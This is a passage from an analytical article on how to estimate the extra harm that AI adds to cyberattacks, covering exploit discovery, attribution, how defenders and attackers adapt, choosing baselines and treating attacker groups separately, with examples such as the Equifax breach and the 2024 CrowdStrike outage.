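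The flaw used against Equifax had been public for two months before the break-in, which gave attackers plenty of time to obtain an exploit. They also had to find the one application that Equifax had overlooked. Murphy and Stone expect AI to speed up this search by comparing scans of the internet with public records. They also expect attackers to prepare several exploits for the same program, so that one patch no longer stops them. In the work-averse model, a second exploit for the same version of a program adds few victims. It would add more if owners patched the first flaw quickly and the second one slowly.

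Their third prediction is that AI will make attackers harder to identify, because investigators rely on habits such as reused code and working hours. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Google recognised AI-written exploits by their textbook style, and the automated system it discovered in November left many traces. But these are only the cases investigators caught, and evidence that AI wrote some code does not identify who was using the AI.

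### How defenders and attackers adapt

An estimate that changes only the attacker's abilities assumes that defence stays the same. Murray and colleagues made this simplification because they expect attackers to adopt AI faster than defenders. If AI doubles the number of attempts while better defence cuts the success rate by 30%, the number of successful attacks rises by 40% rather than 100%.

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls the present a "defender's window", in which AI gives defenders a meaningful but possibly temporary advantage. Software makers can use AI to find and fix flaws before releasing a program, when attackers can't yet examine it. This helps less with software already in use. OpenAI also points to weak access controls and underfunded maintenance, which have troubled defenders for decades. Finding more flaws doesn't help an organisation that can't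 install the patches it already has.

The Golden Gate Institute explains why even well-funded defenders move cautiously. A company that installs an update without testing it may break its own systems. In July 2024, a faulty CrowdStrike update caused outages around the world. An AI security tool might work well for ten months and then mistake a holiday sale for an attack, blocking millions of customers. Attackers, however, can try an unreliable tool and discard it if it fails. The institute concludes that rapid change tends to favour attackers until conditions stabilise.

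More attacks can also provoke responses that make later attacks harder. Victims train their staff, software makers give security a higher priority, and governments prosecute criminals or impose sanctions. These responses take time, so AI could cause a surge of attacks that later subsides, and an estimate for the first year may be a poor guide to the fifth.

Attackers also run into new limits. For example, a criminal who can write unlimited phishing messages may run out of employees worth targeting. One member of the institute's expert panel argued that state spies are generally limited only by the intelligence they need about a target, and that technical ability is more of an obstacle for ransomware groups. The institute therefore expects the largest effects when AI systems cover all the limiting steps of an attack, which is consistent with the novice's thirtyfold gain above.

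### Making an estimate more useful

An estimate of uplift should compare an attacker who has AI with the same attacker using everything else available, including published exploits. Suppose a novice has a 20% chance of breaking in without an exploit, 50% with a published one, and 60% with AI. AI triples the novice's chance compared with having no exploit, but raises it by only a fifth compared with using the published one.

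The right baseline can change within weeks. In the Docklane story, an AI system that wrote a reliable exploit the day after disclosure would have given its users an 18-day head start over attackers who waited for the public one. That could help a lot against firms that patch within a week or two, but would hardly matter against those that stay unpatched for a year.

A published exploit should count toward the baseline only for attackers who can use it. The FortiGate attacker, for example, could not repair exploits that failed. If AI can repair them, it adds to what such an attacker can do, even though the original code was free. An estimate of how much harm one new model would add should also include open-weight models in the baseline. If attackers can already download a model that does the same work, withholding the new one prevents less harm.

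Estimates are also more useful when they treat groups of attackers separately. For each group, the analyst needs to know its size, how many attempts its members make, which step fails most often and how much harm a success does. A single average would hide the difference between the novice, who gains thirtyfold but does little damage, and the state team, which gains only a small percentage but could do enormous damage. It would also hide which safeguard might work against each group. Blocking requests for exploits could stop a novice who has no other source, while a ransom crew might be held back more by a model that refuses to search stolen files.

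Exploit scores can help estimate how much AI adds to attacks, but they don't predict attacks. OpenAI's score on hacking exercises almost tripled in three months, which doesn't imply that the number of successful attacks tripled. In the ransomware model, even an exploit that always worked would raise the success rate by only two thirds. To use a score, an analyst has to decide which step it measures, how often attackers fail at that step now, and what they would do without the AI system. The forecast should specify a date and a countable outcome, such as the number of small firms that suffer a ransomware attack in 2027.
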